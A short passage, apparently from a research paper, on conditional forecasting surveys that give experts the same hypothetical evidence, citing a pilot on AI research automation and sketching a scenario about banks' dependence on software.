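Another method is to give everyone the same imaginary evidence. METR (2025) and the institute tried this in a pilot survey about the automation of AI research, asking eight experts and ten superforecasters what they would expect after several hypothetical developments. A similar survey about organizations could ask people to suppose that in 2029 a regulator finds that a fifth of large banks can no longer lend without their software, and then ask how likely those banks are to be able to lend without it by 2034. Hanson and Kokotajlo could both answer without agreeing on whether the scenario will happen, and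 their answers would show how far apart they are about $W$.
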